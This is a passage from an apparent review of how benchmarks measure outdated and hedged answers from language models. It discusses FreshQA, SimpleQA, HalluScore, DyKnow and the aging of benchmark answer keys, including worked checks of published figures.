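Wagner also measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerability with only 0.54 to 0.67. The hidden state predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

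That last result is less impressive because a classifier that saw only the words of the question, and nothing from the model, reached 0.87. It could do this because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ from the others in subject and vocabulary. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. There, the words alone gave 0.59, the hidden state 0.69 to 0.73, and confidence 0.50 to 0.58. The two signals still differ, but the one for unanswerable questions is moderate at best.

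When told to check the premise of each question, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it claimed that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the hidden-state score marked as suspicious, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

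Abstaining also worked better with both signals. Under the same limits on bad answers, Llama kept 12 of its 16 correct answers in the test set when each signal had its own threshold, and 5 when the rule used confidence alone. Sixteen answers are too few for a precise estimate, and much larger models may behave differently.

Wagner did not test outdated answers, and there is little reason to expect either signal to catch them. "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" is answerable, and a model trained on thousands of mentions of Juventus may give that answer with high confidence. The model needs to detect that the fact may have changed since its training data ended. Model answers often indicate this possibility with a hedge, such as "As of my last update, Juventus".

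### How benchmarks grade a hedge

FreshQA has the most explicit rule for such hedges. Vu and colleagues divide its 600 questions equally among four types:

- never-changing, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping;
- slow-changing, where the answer typically changes over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers;
- fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film;
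- false-premise, where the model has to point out the mistake to get credit.

Human graders marked each reply in two modes. In Relaxed mode, the main answer has to be correct, but minor false or outdated details elsewhere do not matter. In Strict mode, every claim has to be correct and up to date, and a cutoff warning is accepted only if the fact has evidently not changed. For example, a reply passes both modes if it says that "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021", the first footballer to score 100 international goals was Ali Daei, because who was first cannot change. A reply with the same warning that the United Nations had 193 members passes Relaxed but fails Strict, although 193 was still correct, because a reader cannot tell whether the number has changed.

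The rule cut GPT-4's accuracy on the 125 slow-changing test questions from 35.2% in Relaxed mode to 4.0% in Strict, or from 44 credited answers to 5. Flan-PaLM, an older Google model that gave short answers, scored 24.8% in both modes, so GPT-4 got more main answers right but scored far lower in Strict mode. Vu and colleagues attribute the overall drop in GPT-4's accuracy mainly to refusals and replies that open with a cutoff warning. Refusals fail in both modes, so the warnings are the likely cause of GPT-4's lower score in Strict mode.

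Vu and colleagues also suggest using the difference between the two modes to measure hallucination. This works for a model that adds false details to a correct answer. For GPT-4, it would count many correct answers as hallucinations because the model said how old its information was. A plain "193" from the same 2021 data would pass Strict mode. Under this rule, a model never gains credit for admitting that its knowledge is old, and it often loses credit. The rule is still defensible, because someone who asks a question today wants today's answer, and a dated reply leaves them to check it.

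SimpleQA ignores the hedge and grades the answer. SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, keeps this rule but treats replies that list several candidates differently. Asked for the names of Obama's daughters, a model might reply "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie". The original grader marked this as incorrect, while SimpleQA Verified counts such a reply as not attempted unless it settles on one candidate. "Juventus or Al-Nassr, I'm not sure which" would also count as not attempted. The results table labels the share of questions not attempted "Hedged", even though a hedged reply that commits to one answer is graded as correct or incorrect.

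*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) gives hedging more weight. Human annotators labelled the replies of 17 models to its 827 Arabic questions. The benchmark counts a confident wrong answer as a hallucination. If the model expresses uncertainty, the wrong answer counts only as an error, because the model has not presented it as a fact. "I don't know" does not count as a hallucination either.

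GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25.15%, and the Arabic model Noon had the highest, at 85.01%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Alansari and Luqman selected or wrote the questions to provoke hallucinations. They also do not measure accuracy, since the replies not labeled as factual hallucinations include correct answers, abstentions and hedged errors. Hedges may be rare in the data, because the prompt asked for brief answers without details.

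*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* counts a hedged answer as a form of restraint whether or not the answer is correct. The table applies each rule to three replies about Ronaldo's club on 5 December 2026, when the correct answer was Al-Nassr.

| Rule | "Juventus" | "As of my last update, Juventus, but he may have moved since" | "As of my last update, Al-Nassr, but he may have moved since" |
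|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, Relaxed | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| FreshQA, Strict | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| HalluScore | Hallucination | Error, not hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* | Confident and wrong | Hedge, counted as restraint | Hedge, counted as restraint |

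The hedged Juventus reply is a failure under FreshQA and SimpleQA, a lesser error under HalluScore and a success under the last rule. A model trained to attach a cutoff warning to every answer would score worse on FreshQA's Strict mode and much better on HalluScore, with no change in its factual knowledge. The warning would also be useless to readers, because it would not show them which answers to check. A hedge is informative only if the model uses it more often for facts that are likely to have changed, and none of these rules tests for that.

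### Restraint when the answer is unavailable

To judge whether a model was right to hold back, a researcher needs to know whether it could have answered. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* fixes this in advance through the choice of questions. Its benchmark, EHQ-3000, has four groups of 750:

- questions about people, places and works that do not exist;
- questions about events after the models' cutoffs;
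- questions about real but very obscure facts;
- questions about a document from which the researchers have removed the answer.

Fourteen models answered the questions in August 2026, without search tools or step-by-step reasoning. A program labelled each reply as an abstention, a hedge, a confident correct answer or a confident wrong one. "Confident" here means only that the reply contains no hedge. The models gave their confidence separately, as a number.

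The study reports three scores. Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance of falsehood is the share that are not confident wrong answers. Calibration measures how closely the stated confidence matches accuracy on the unhedged answers. The overall score is the average of the three, weighted 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 respectively.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | Overall |
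|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude 5 Sonnet ranked first and GPT-4o mini last. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained the most, but its stated confidence predicted its accuracy much less well than Sonnet's did.

Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on post-cutoff events, with a correlation of 0.95. Neither score was clearly related to performance on the incomplete documents. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on invented entities and first on documents. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge may be a different skill from noticing a gap in a text.

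As a control for the document questions, the researchers put the missing answer back and asked again, this time counting a refusal as wrong. Across 3,624 pairs, models withheld an answer in 96.6% of cases when it was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there. This is good evidence that they were responding to the missing information rather than refusing everything. Low scorers could also find an answer when the document contained it. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 restored questions right but ranked twelfth overall.

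The other groups have no such control. Without matching questions about events before the cutoff, a model that declined every question about current politics would get full marks for restraint on the political questions. Declining scores higher even when the model knows the answer. Leaving calibration aside, each abstention or hedge adds 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 points, a confident correct answer 0.45, and a confident wrong answer nothing. This does little harm where a correct answer could only be luck, but models gave confident correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions and would have scored higher on each of these by saying "I don't know".

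The program's labels are another weakness. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when the task was only to separate restraint from confident answers. The program was especially poor at recognizing hedges and underestimated the rate of restraint in this sample by about 14 percentage points. The four Claude models still ranked highest under the human labels, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores or the split between abstentions and hedges.

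The post-cutoff questions come closest to measuring outdated answers, but a confident wrong answer gets the same label whether the model names last year's champion or a team that never won.

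## When the answer key is out of date

Every scoring rule described so far depends on the reference answer being correct on the evaluation date. But a benchmark's answer key, the full set of its reference answers, can become outdated just as a model can. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the most populous country in the world from SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023. The reference answer is China, but the correct answer is now India.

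| Model's answer | Reference answer | Current answer | Mark | What is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | India | India | Correct | Nothing |
| China | India | India | Incorrect | The model |
| India | China | India | Incorrect | The key |
| China | China | India | Correct | Both |
| Brazil | China | India | Incorrect | The key, though the mark is right anyway |

With the old key, a model gets no point for the correct answer, India, but gets one for the outdated answer, China. A developer who updated the model's knowledge would see its score on this question fall.

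### Two questions about Australian medicine

Both problems appeared in *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow. All 28 models were wrong on a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation. The answer key was current, but 25 of the models gave the earlier Australian rule.

Another question was about how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The reference answer, ten years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review article. Since 2020, the national guideline has set a minimum of five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen models gave the current rule and received no credit, while eight received credit for the 2017 rule.

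Most models failed both questions, so the scores alone don't show which one had the faulty key. Agreement among the models is not a reliable guide either. On a billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, and the primary source contradicted it.

AusClinBench has an automatic check that downloads each source again and confirms that the sentence supporting the reference answer is still there. The check missed the rheumatic fever error. It can detect an edited page, but the text of an old review stays the same after a new guideline replaces the review.

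Epstein corrected the answer key in October 2026, which changed each model's score by 0.7 points. Even a change that small can matter in a small benchmark. Under Epstein's decision rule, models fail if the leading model's whole confidence interval is below 95%. Before the correction, one more error in the key could have led to that result, but now it would take two.

### How Jiang and colleagues looked for changed answers

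Jiang and colleagues examined five older benchmarks that researchers still use heavily. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024 alone. They focused on the time-sensitive questions in each:

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% |
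| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% |

Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, decides three times whether a question has a verifiable answer that can change, and the majority decision counts.
2. A search engine looks for the current answer on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini extracts it from the results.
3. If Wikipedia doesn't cover the question, the system splits it into two to four smaller questions and searches Google. It repeats this up to 15 times, until Qwen2.5-14B judges the facts sufficient.
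4. A language model judges whether two answers state the same fact. This allows comparisons between the reference answer, the current answer and a model's reply.

All the searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025. Wikipedia supplied the answer for only 22.3% of the questions, so most of the current answers came from the wider web.

### The three metrics

Let *r* be the reference answer, *w* the current answer in the world and *m* the model's reply. With *N* for the number of time-sensitive questions in a benchmark, the metrics are:

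Dataset Drift Score = (questions where *r* ≠ *w*) / *N*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (questions where *m* = *w* and *m* ≠ *r*) / *N*

Temporal Alignment Gap = (questions where *m* = *w*) / *N* − (questions where *m* = *r*) / *N*

The drift score describes the answer key and does not depend on any model. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but the benchmark marks it wrong. The gap is the model's accuracy measured against current facts ("Temporal Accuracy") minus its accuracy measured against the key ("Benchmark Fidelity"). It is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the key.

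Jiang and colleagues illustrate the metrics with the population question, for a model that answers India. The formulas give the following contributions for that reply and two others:

| Model's reply | Drift score | Misleading rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The misleading rate leaves out half of the problem, because it ignores the model that answers China and gets a point for it. The published figures are enough to fill this in. A reply that matches both the key and the world adds one to each accuracy and cancels out of the gap. The gap is therefore the misleading rate minus the share of replies that match only the key, so

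Outdated replies marked correct = Evaluation Misleading Rate − Temporal Alignment Gap

This assumes that the reference answer was once right.

### What the study found

The published drift scores were 24.19% for Natural Questions, 28.26% for SelfAware, 36.88% for TruthfulQA, 37.05% for TriviaQA and 63.78% for BoolQ. Jiang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks drift more, but TriviaQA is five years older than TruthfulQA and has nearly the same score. The kind of question also matters. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions by how often their answers change, and an answer key will go out of date sooner if more of its answers change quickly.

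The eight models were GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate ranged from 17.11% on BoolQ to 24.06% on Natural Questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's ranged from 7.56% to 14.49% across the five benchmarks. Better-informed models tend to lose more points to an old answer key, because they give more current answers that contradict it.

The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. These are the results for three models on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, with the last column calculated from the formula above:

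| Model | Accuracy against the key | Accuracy against the world | Current, marked wrong | Outdated, marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.00% | 57.56% | 7.56% | 20.00% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.11% | 63.78% | 16.00% | 11.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.33% | 77.78% | 17.11% | 12.66% |

Llama leads Qwen by 11 points and nearly ties with GPT-4o-mini when graded against the answer key, but it trails Qwen by 6 points and GPT-4o-mini by 20 when graded against current facts. Some of Llama's "outdated" replies may be guesses, because once the answer to a yes/no question has changed, any wrong reply matches the old answer.

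BoolQ was originally a reading test, and each question comes with a supporting passage. The figures above are for questions without the passage. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell from +2.67 to −12.22 points. The gaps of GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral's Ministral-8B also went from positive to negative, while Llama-2-7B's gap hardly changed.

Questions whose reference answer is still current don't affect the gap, so Qwen2.5-7B's fall of 14.89 points must come from questions whose reference and current answers differ. If every reply was a yes or a no, each switch from the current answer to the old one counts twice, so the fall corresponds to a net switch to the old answer on about 33 of BoolQ's 450 time-sensitive questions. This is good evidence that an old document can override a model's newer knowledge, although models are supposed to follow the passage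 in a reading test.

### Problems with the numbers

The headline range of 24% to 64% is probably wrong at both ends. On BoolQ, 77.78% of GPT-4o-mini's replies matched the current answer: 17.11% contradicted the key and 60.67% agreed with it. The key must therefore be current for at least 60.67% of the questions, so the drift score can't be higher than 39.33%. The published figure is 63.78%.

On Natural Questions, the published drift score for GPT-4o-mini is instead too low. 24.06% of the model's replies matched only the current answer and 11.02% matched only the key, so the score must be at least 35.08%, but the published figure is 24.19%. This score and the previous one each equal Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the world on the same benchmark to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. These limits assume that the judge compares answers consistently. It was 97% accurate in a human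 check, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain differences this large. The other three drift scores, from 28% to 37%, agree with the rest of the tables to within about a point.

Errors in the retrieved answers affect all five scores, because a wrong retrieved answer can make a correct key look outdated. Human reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.52% accurate, with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). If 10.5% of the retrieved answers are wrong and none of those match the key, SelfAware's true drift would be about 20% instead of 28%.

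The pipeline can also miss real changes. Qwen2.5-14B is instructed to accept information that is "not the most recent" and to reject it as outdated only if it is more than ten years behind. An old web page could therefore confirm an outdated reference answer.

A mismatch also doesn't prove that a key has aged, because the reference answer may have been wrong from the start. In the public reviews of the paper, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The reference answer is yes, and they call the question's passage outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts. But the passage describes a paid version without adverts, which implies that a free version already existed. The drift score would count this question as changed whether its answer had become outdated or had always been wrong.

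The choice of models also limits the study. The open models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all eight came out between July 2023 and September 2024. A newer model has usually learned more of the recent answers, so it should lose points more often under an old key. The rheumatic fever question is consistent with this, since 19 of the 28 newer models Epstein tested lost a point for giving the current rule, but it is only one question.

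### Objections from the reviewers

Jiang and colleagues published the paper in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. One reviewer objected that the drift scores make the problem look bigger than it is, because they leave out questions that are not time-sensitive. The reviewer multiplied each drift score by the share of time-sensitive questions to get the share of the whole benchmark that has changed, which came to 0.82% for TriviaQA, 2.46% for Natural Questions, 3.15% for SelfAware, 7.22% for TruthfulQA and 8.77% for BoolQ. The BoolQ figure relies on the doubtful drift score and should be at most 5.4%, and the Natural Questions figure should be at least 3.6%.

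Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole-benchmark share understates the bias, since their metrics are meant to measure errors among the time-sensitive questions. Both sides have a point, because the two measures suit different purposes. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the gap of 13.04 points shrinks to about 1.3 points when spread over the full benchmark. A gap of that size could reorder two closely matched models but would rarely change the overall results much. The time-sensitive questions are the relevant ones for judging whether a model's knowledge is current, and the bias on those questions is substantial.

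Reviewers also complained that the paper diagnoses a well-known problem without offering a solution. Jiang and colleagues answered that a short paper can be purely diagnostic, and that nobody had systematically measured how outdated the popular benchmarks had become. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) was at least a partial precedent. It had people write answers with dates attached for items from Natural Questions. Of 476 questions in one test, 209 (44%) had acquired a new answer between 2018 and February 2021. Zhang and Choi included extra questions with answers in tables, which are more often time-sensitive, so the percentage does not apply to Natural Questions as a whole. Still, it is another reason to doubt a drift score of only 24% in 2025.

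A third objection was that the pipeline looked too expensive for benchmark maintainers. Jiang and colleagues calculated that finding current answers for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each, nearly all for search fees. That excludes the cost of running Qwen2.5-14B on their own hardware and of the human checking needed with a 10% error rate. A benchmark that uses only questions whose answers never change, such as SimpleQA, avoids the expense but doesn't measure current knowledge.

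Even benchmarks built around recent facts need this checking. Hu, Singh and colleagues (*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, 2026) collected 144 questions from FreshQA and two other benchmarks, and checked the reference answers by hand before analyzing why models had failed. In 76% of the annotation errors they found, the answer had changed since it was written, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported it. They counted these cases separately from model failures.

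## Labelling a wrong answer from a dated list of past answers

Benchmark maintainers who keep old reference answers, with the dates between which each was correct, can recognise models that still give them. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the pre-reform answers for this purpose and includes units that the reform did not change as a control. For a fact that has changed several times, a benchmark needs every answer and its dates.

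### From a reply to a label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fetch the question's answer timeline as it stands on the evaluation date.
2. Put the reply and every name on the timeline into the same form, so that capitals, accents and punctuation make no difference, and add known aliases.
3. Look for a name on the timeline that matches the reply.
4. Label the reply correct if it matches the current answer, outdated if it matches only a former one, and unmatched if it matches nothing and isn't an abstention.

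For the first step, most researchers use Wikidata, which stores a fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as Ronaldo, "member of sports team" and Al-Nassr. Many values also have start and end dates. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests models on facts that changed after their cutoff, groups the entries with the same subject and property and sorts them by start date. It leaves out facts that changed and then changed back, because the same name is then both a former answer and the current one. For example, Ronaldo rejoined Manchester United in 2021, twelve years after leaving, so a model whose training data ended in 2008 would have been marked correct that autumn for answering "Manchester United".

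The dates in the list can be wrong. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often inaccurate, particularly when a player was on loan. They took the athletes' careers from the sports site Sofascore instead, and filled in other missing updates by hand from Wikipedia. If a former club is missing from the list, an outdated answer naming that club will be mislabelled as a hallucination.

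*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes in unusual detail how to match names in answers about office-holders. After cleaning up the text, its program searches for the exact name, then for the name's significant words without titles, then for the surname alone, and finally tries two looser matches on a single word. It stops at the first match.

The looser matches are necessary because a model may well answer "Merkel" when the timeline has "Angela Merkel", but they also cause mistakes. An invented British prime minister called David Brown could match Gordon Brown, so the reply would count as outdated. If a reply fits more than one person, the program treats it as no match. "Bush" fits two former US presidents, so it would count as an invention, although it is outdated whichever Bush the model meant.

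The program looks for refusal phrases only if it finds no name from the timeline. "I'm not sure, but perhaps Juventus" would therefore be labelled an outdated answer, not an abstention. DyKnow, by Mousavi and colleagues, has no label for abstentions, so "I don't know" counts as "irrelevant", as does "Los Angeles Lakers".

### Old at the cutoff, or only since

A model's training cutoff divides outdated answers into two groups. Some were still correct at the cutoff and became wrong later. Others were already wrong when the training data ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* makes this division by comparing the cutoff with the end of the matched person's time in office, as part of a finer classification of replies. Applied to Ronaldo's clubs, the same comparison gives:

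| Reply | Model with data up to December 2020 | Model with data up to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Juventus | Current at the cutoff | Already old at the cutoff |
| Real Madrid | Already old at the cutoff | Already old at the cutoff |
| Manchester United | Already old (left in 2009) | Already old (left in 2022) |

Manchester United appears with two dates because Ronaldo had two spells there. For people who return to an office, the program uses the most recently ended term that began before the cutoff.

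The first model's "Juventus" is the newest answer it could have learned, so the obvious remedy is newer training data. The second model may have a parametric temporal conflict, but it may also have guessed or never learned the newer answer, and the dates are not enough to tell which.

The division also depends on knowing the cutoff. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested models on amounts, rates and age limits in Norwegian law. The developer's stated cutoff for one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, is July 2025, but in 69 answers the model gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge. A model's statements about its own training are not reliable, but a 15-month gap is large enough to matter. If a rate changed in January 2025, the previous rate was out of date by the developer's cutoff but still current at the cutoff the model gave.

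### What DyKnow found

Mousavi and colleagues used dated lists of past answers to label the replies of 24 models to questions about 130 facts. The facts concern the leaders of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 organizations. The researchers chose prominent subjects, starting from lists such as the 50 largest economies, so that the subjects would appear often in most models' training data. They asked each question in three wordings and compared the replies with the Wikidata timelines as of 18 December 2023.

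Bloom and OLMo 7B, two open models, both got 35% of the 130 facts right, so binary grading would have shown no difference between them. But 49% of Bloom's answers were outdated and 16% were irrelevant, compared with 36% and 29% of OLMo's.

These figures depend heavily on how the three wordings are combined. Under the paper's "Upper Bound" rule, a fact counts as correct if any of the three replies is correct, and as outdated if none is correct but at least one is outdated. It counts as unmatched only if all three replies are unmatched. A model that answers "Lakers", "Lakers" and "Juventus" therefore gets the label "outdated". If each reply had an independent 40% chance of being unmatched, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the facts would be labelled unmatched.

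An appendix gives the plain average over the three wordings instead. Each cell below lists the percentages of correct, outdated and unmatched answers:

| Model | Best of three wordings | Average of three wordings | Same answer to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 35 / 49 / 16 | 24 / 36 / 40 | 25% |
| OLMo 7B | 35 / 36 / 29 | 35 / 29 / 36 | 23% |
| Llama-3 | 57 / 36 / 7 | 37 / 34 / 29 | 25% |
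| GPT-4 | 80 / 13 / 7 | 77 / 15 / 8 | 94% |

Under the first rule, Bloom gave three times as many outdated answers as unmatched ones, but on average it gave slightly more unmatched answers than outdated ones. GPT-4's results barely change because it nearly always gave the same answer.

The row for OLMo 7B looks wrong. If the model gave the same answer to all three wordings for only 23% of the facts, it was right all three times on at most 23%. It could then be right twice on another 12%, which makes the highest possible average 23 + 12 × ⅔, or 31%, not 35%. The agreement figure could be too low if two spellings of a name are counted as different answers. But every other model with agreement near 25% loses at least ten points of accuracy when averaged over the three wordings, so I would not rely much on OLMo's tie with Bloom.

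The best-of-three rule is reasonable for finding out whether a model has the current answer stored somewhere. It is poor for comparing outdated answers with unmatched ones, because it labels every mixture of the two "outdated". Someone who asks a question once gets something closer to the model's average answer than to its best of three.

Mousavi and colleagues also used the dates to estimate the age of each model's training data. ChatGPT's newest answers were from 2021 and GPT-4's from 2022 and 2023, which fits OpenAI's stated cutoffs of September 2021 and April 2023. OpenELM 1.1B, which Apple released in 2024, mostly gave answers from 2012 to 2016, and the researchers concluded that it had learned from older data. But a model trained on newer data could also give mostly old answers, so a model's newest answers are better evidence of its cutoff than its typical ones.

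### Newer models

The models DyKnow tested are now old, and later work on the same kinds of facts only partly updates its results. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, which generates questions automatically from databases with dated entries. Its Wikipedia questions use data from January 2025 and follow DyKnow's method of choosing subjects. On questions about the present, GPT-4o was right 73.9% of the time and the eight models tested averaged 56.9%. These results don't separate outdated wrong answers from unmatched ones.

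Zhu and colleagues, who tested 15 models on countries, companies, athletes and organizations, come closer. In one experiment, they sorted the wrong answers by whether they appeared on the timeline. Without documents to read, GPT-4o gave another value from the timeline 13.6% of the time and an irrelevant one equally often. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the shares were 20.5% and 24.6%. About half of each model's errors were therefore correct answers for some other date. They were not necessarily outdated, because the questions asked about past dates and a value from the timeline could be too recent as well as too old.

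Nicolaysen tested the most recent models in this group, from October 2026, and the results look very different from DyKnow's. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% of 880 questions correctly and gave outdated values for 6.5%, while 41% of its answers (359) matched nothing in the legal record. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the generation of model. Presidents and footballers are widely written about, but few web pages mention the amounts in a Norwegian regulation, and a model can easily produce a plausible number.

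Some of those 359 answers may be values that once applied, because the records for a provision do not always go back to its beginning. Nicolaysen therefore treats the share as an upper limit on values that never applied. The questions also name a date, so "outdated" here means older than that date. Even so, outdated answers clearly don't outnumber unmatched ones everywhere, and a ratio measured on famous people should not be applied to law.

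### How well the labels agree with people

Kim, Wang and colleagues checked DyKnow's labels on 1,000 replies from eight models. Five graduate students judged the replies, with at least two judging each one. For each label, precision is the share of replies with that label that should have had it, according to the students. Recall is the share that received the label among all replies the students judged should have it. F1 combines the two, as it does for SimpleQA.

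| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 when start dates are checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Outdated | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Incorrect (DyKnow's "irrelevant") | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The last column shows the paper's own metric, time accuracy, which is the share of required dates that a reply gets right. The researchers ask the model to say when its answer became true, as in "Al-Nassr, since January 2023", and check that date as well as the name. A question about the present requires only a start date. Some other questions also require an end date, and a reply that gets only one of the two dates right receives half credit.

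The test is much harder when models must give the date as well as the name. On the Wikipedia questions about the present, average accuracy fell from 56.9% for the name alone to 35.2% for both. Gemma2-27B fell from 69.3% to 32.8%, and GPT-4o lost its lead to Llama3.1-70B. A reply without a date counts as wrong, so part of the fall may come from models not following the required format.

The dates also explain much of the disagreement in the table. The paper describes the replies in the top row as having both the right name and the right date. DyKnow's labels are based only on names, so a reply that names the right king but invents the year of his accession is labelled "correct", and the students would not label it that way. This accounts for the low precision of "correct". It also accounts for the low recall of "incorrect", because the missing replies were given one of the other two labels.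 With the dates checked, recall for "incorrect" rises from 0.60 to 0.84.

The precision of 0.32 means that about two in three replies labelled "incorrect" deserved a different label. The paper doesn't explain this, but the procedure suggests a reason. The program labels a reply "incorrect" when it matches no listed answer, so the label covers every reply that uses an unknown alias, gives an answer missing from the timeline, or contains a name that the program failed to extract. A wrong date can't be the cause, since these replies had already failed to match by name.

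Capable models give few truly incorrect replies, so a handful of replies mislabelled as incorrect can outnumber them. Suppose that 8 of a model's 125 replies are truly incorrect and the program finds 5 of them. If matching also fails for 10 of the other 117 replies, the label's precision is only 5/15, or 33%, even though the program handled more than 90% of those 117 replies correctly.

Checking dates raises precision to 0.58, though it does not fix failed name matches. It adds many replies with a listed name and a wrong date, which the students also considered incorrect, so the failed matches become a smaller part of the category. The F1 of 0.39 therefore reflects a stricter standard as well as faulty matching, and does not measure the accuracy of name matching alone. Anyone who wants to use the unmatched rate as an upper limit on fabrication should have a person read the unmatched replies,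 which are usually few.

A start date also helps distinguish recalled answers from guesses. A model that answers "Juventus, since July 2018" almost certainly learned about the transfer in training, because a guess would rarely get the month right. A wrong date is weaker evidence of guessing, since a model can have learned who runs a company but not when that person started.

### Accidental matches

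With some idea of how often guesses land on former answers, a researcher can correct the counts of outdated and unmatched answers.

Suppose each question has ten plausible wrong names, three of them former answers, and a model gives 20 answers labelled outdated and 14 labelled unmatched. If the model's wrong guesses are spread evenly over the ten names, 70% of them will be unmatched. The 14 unmatched answers then imply 14/0.7 = 20 wrong guesses, 6 of which match a former answer and are labelled outdated. Only 14 of the 20 answers labelled outdated are therefore truly outdated.

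More generally, let *O* and *U* be the numbers of outdated and unmatched answers, and let *p* be the share of wrong guesses that land on a former answer. Then

Truly outdated answers = *O* − *U* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The example sets *p* at 0.3, but it could be higher, because models tend to guess famous names and former presidents and champions are famous. If *p* were 0.5, only 6 of the 20 answers labelled outdated would really be outdated, and at 0.59 none would be. The formula also assumes that every unmatched answer is a guess, which is false if some came from a rumour in the training data. It illustrates how sensitive the label is to *p*, but it shouldn't be used to adjust published results without a good estimate of *p*.

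When the answer to a yes/no question has changed, *p* is 1 and the formula cannot be used, so remembered answers cannot be separated from guesses by counting, however many answers are counted.

Nicolaysen's study is an example of this problem. One of its hypotheses was that models give outdated values more often for rules that took effect after their cutoff, and the main test supported it. Across five models, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher for the newer rules (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9). But the newer rules also had more earlier values that differed from the correct one, about 8 to 10 on average compared with about 6 for the older rules, so a guessed number had more chances to match one.

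A planned check counted only the most recent differing value as outdated, so that every question had a single target. The difference shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, and Nicolaysen concluded that the support for the hypothesis was not robust. The check is strict because it also excludes older values that a model recalled rather than guessed, and only 56% of all the outdated answers were the most recent differing value. It is therefore unclear how much of the 17.8 points came from luck.

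A model that knows only an old rule can also be marked correct by coincidence. In 234 of the 880 questions, an earlier value was the same as the correct one, usually because the rate had not changed since the previous version.

### Medical verdicts with three possible answers

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, studied outdated medical knowledge using reviews from Cochrane, an organization that pools the evidence on medical questions and updates its reviews as new studies appear. They assigned each review's conclusion one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The verdict had changed for 512 of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 update found that they may help.

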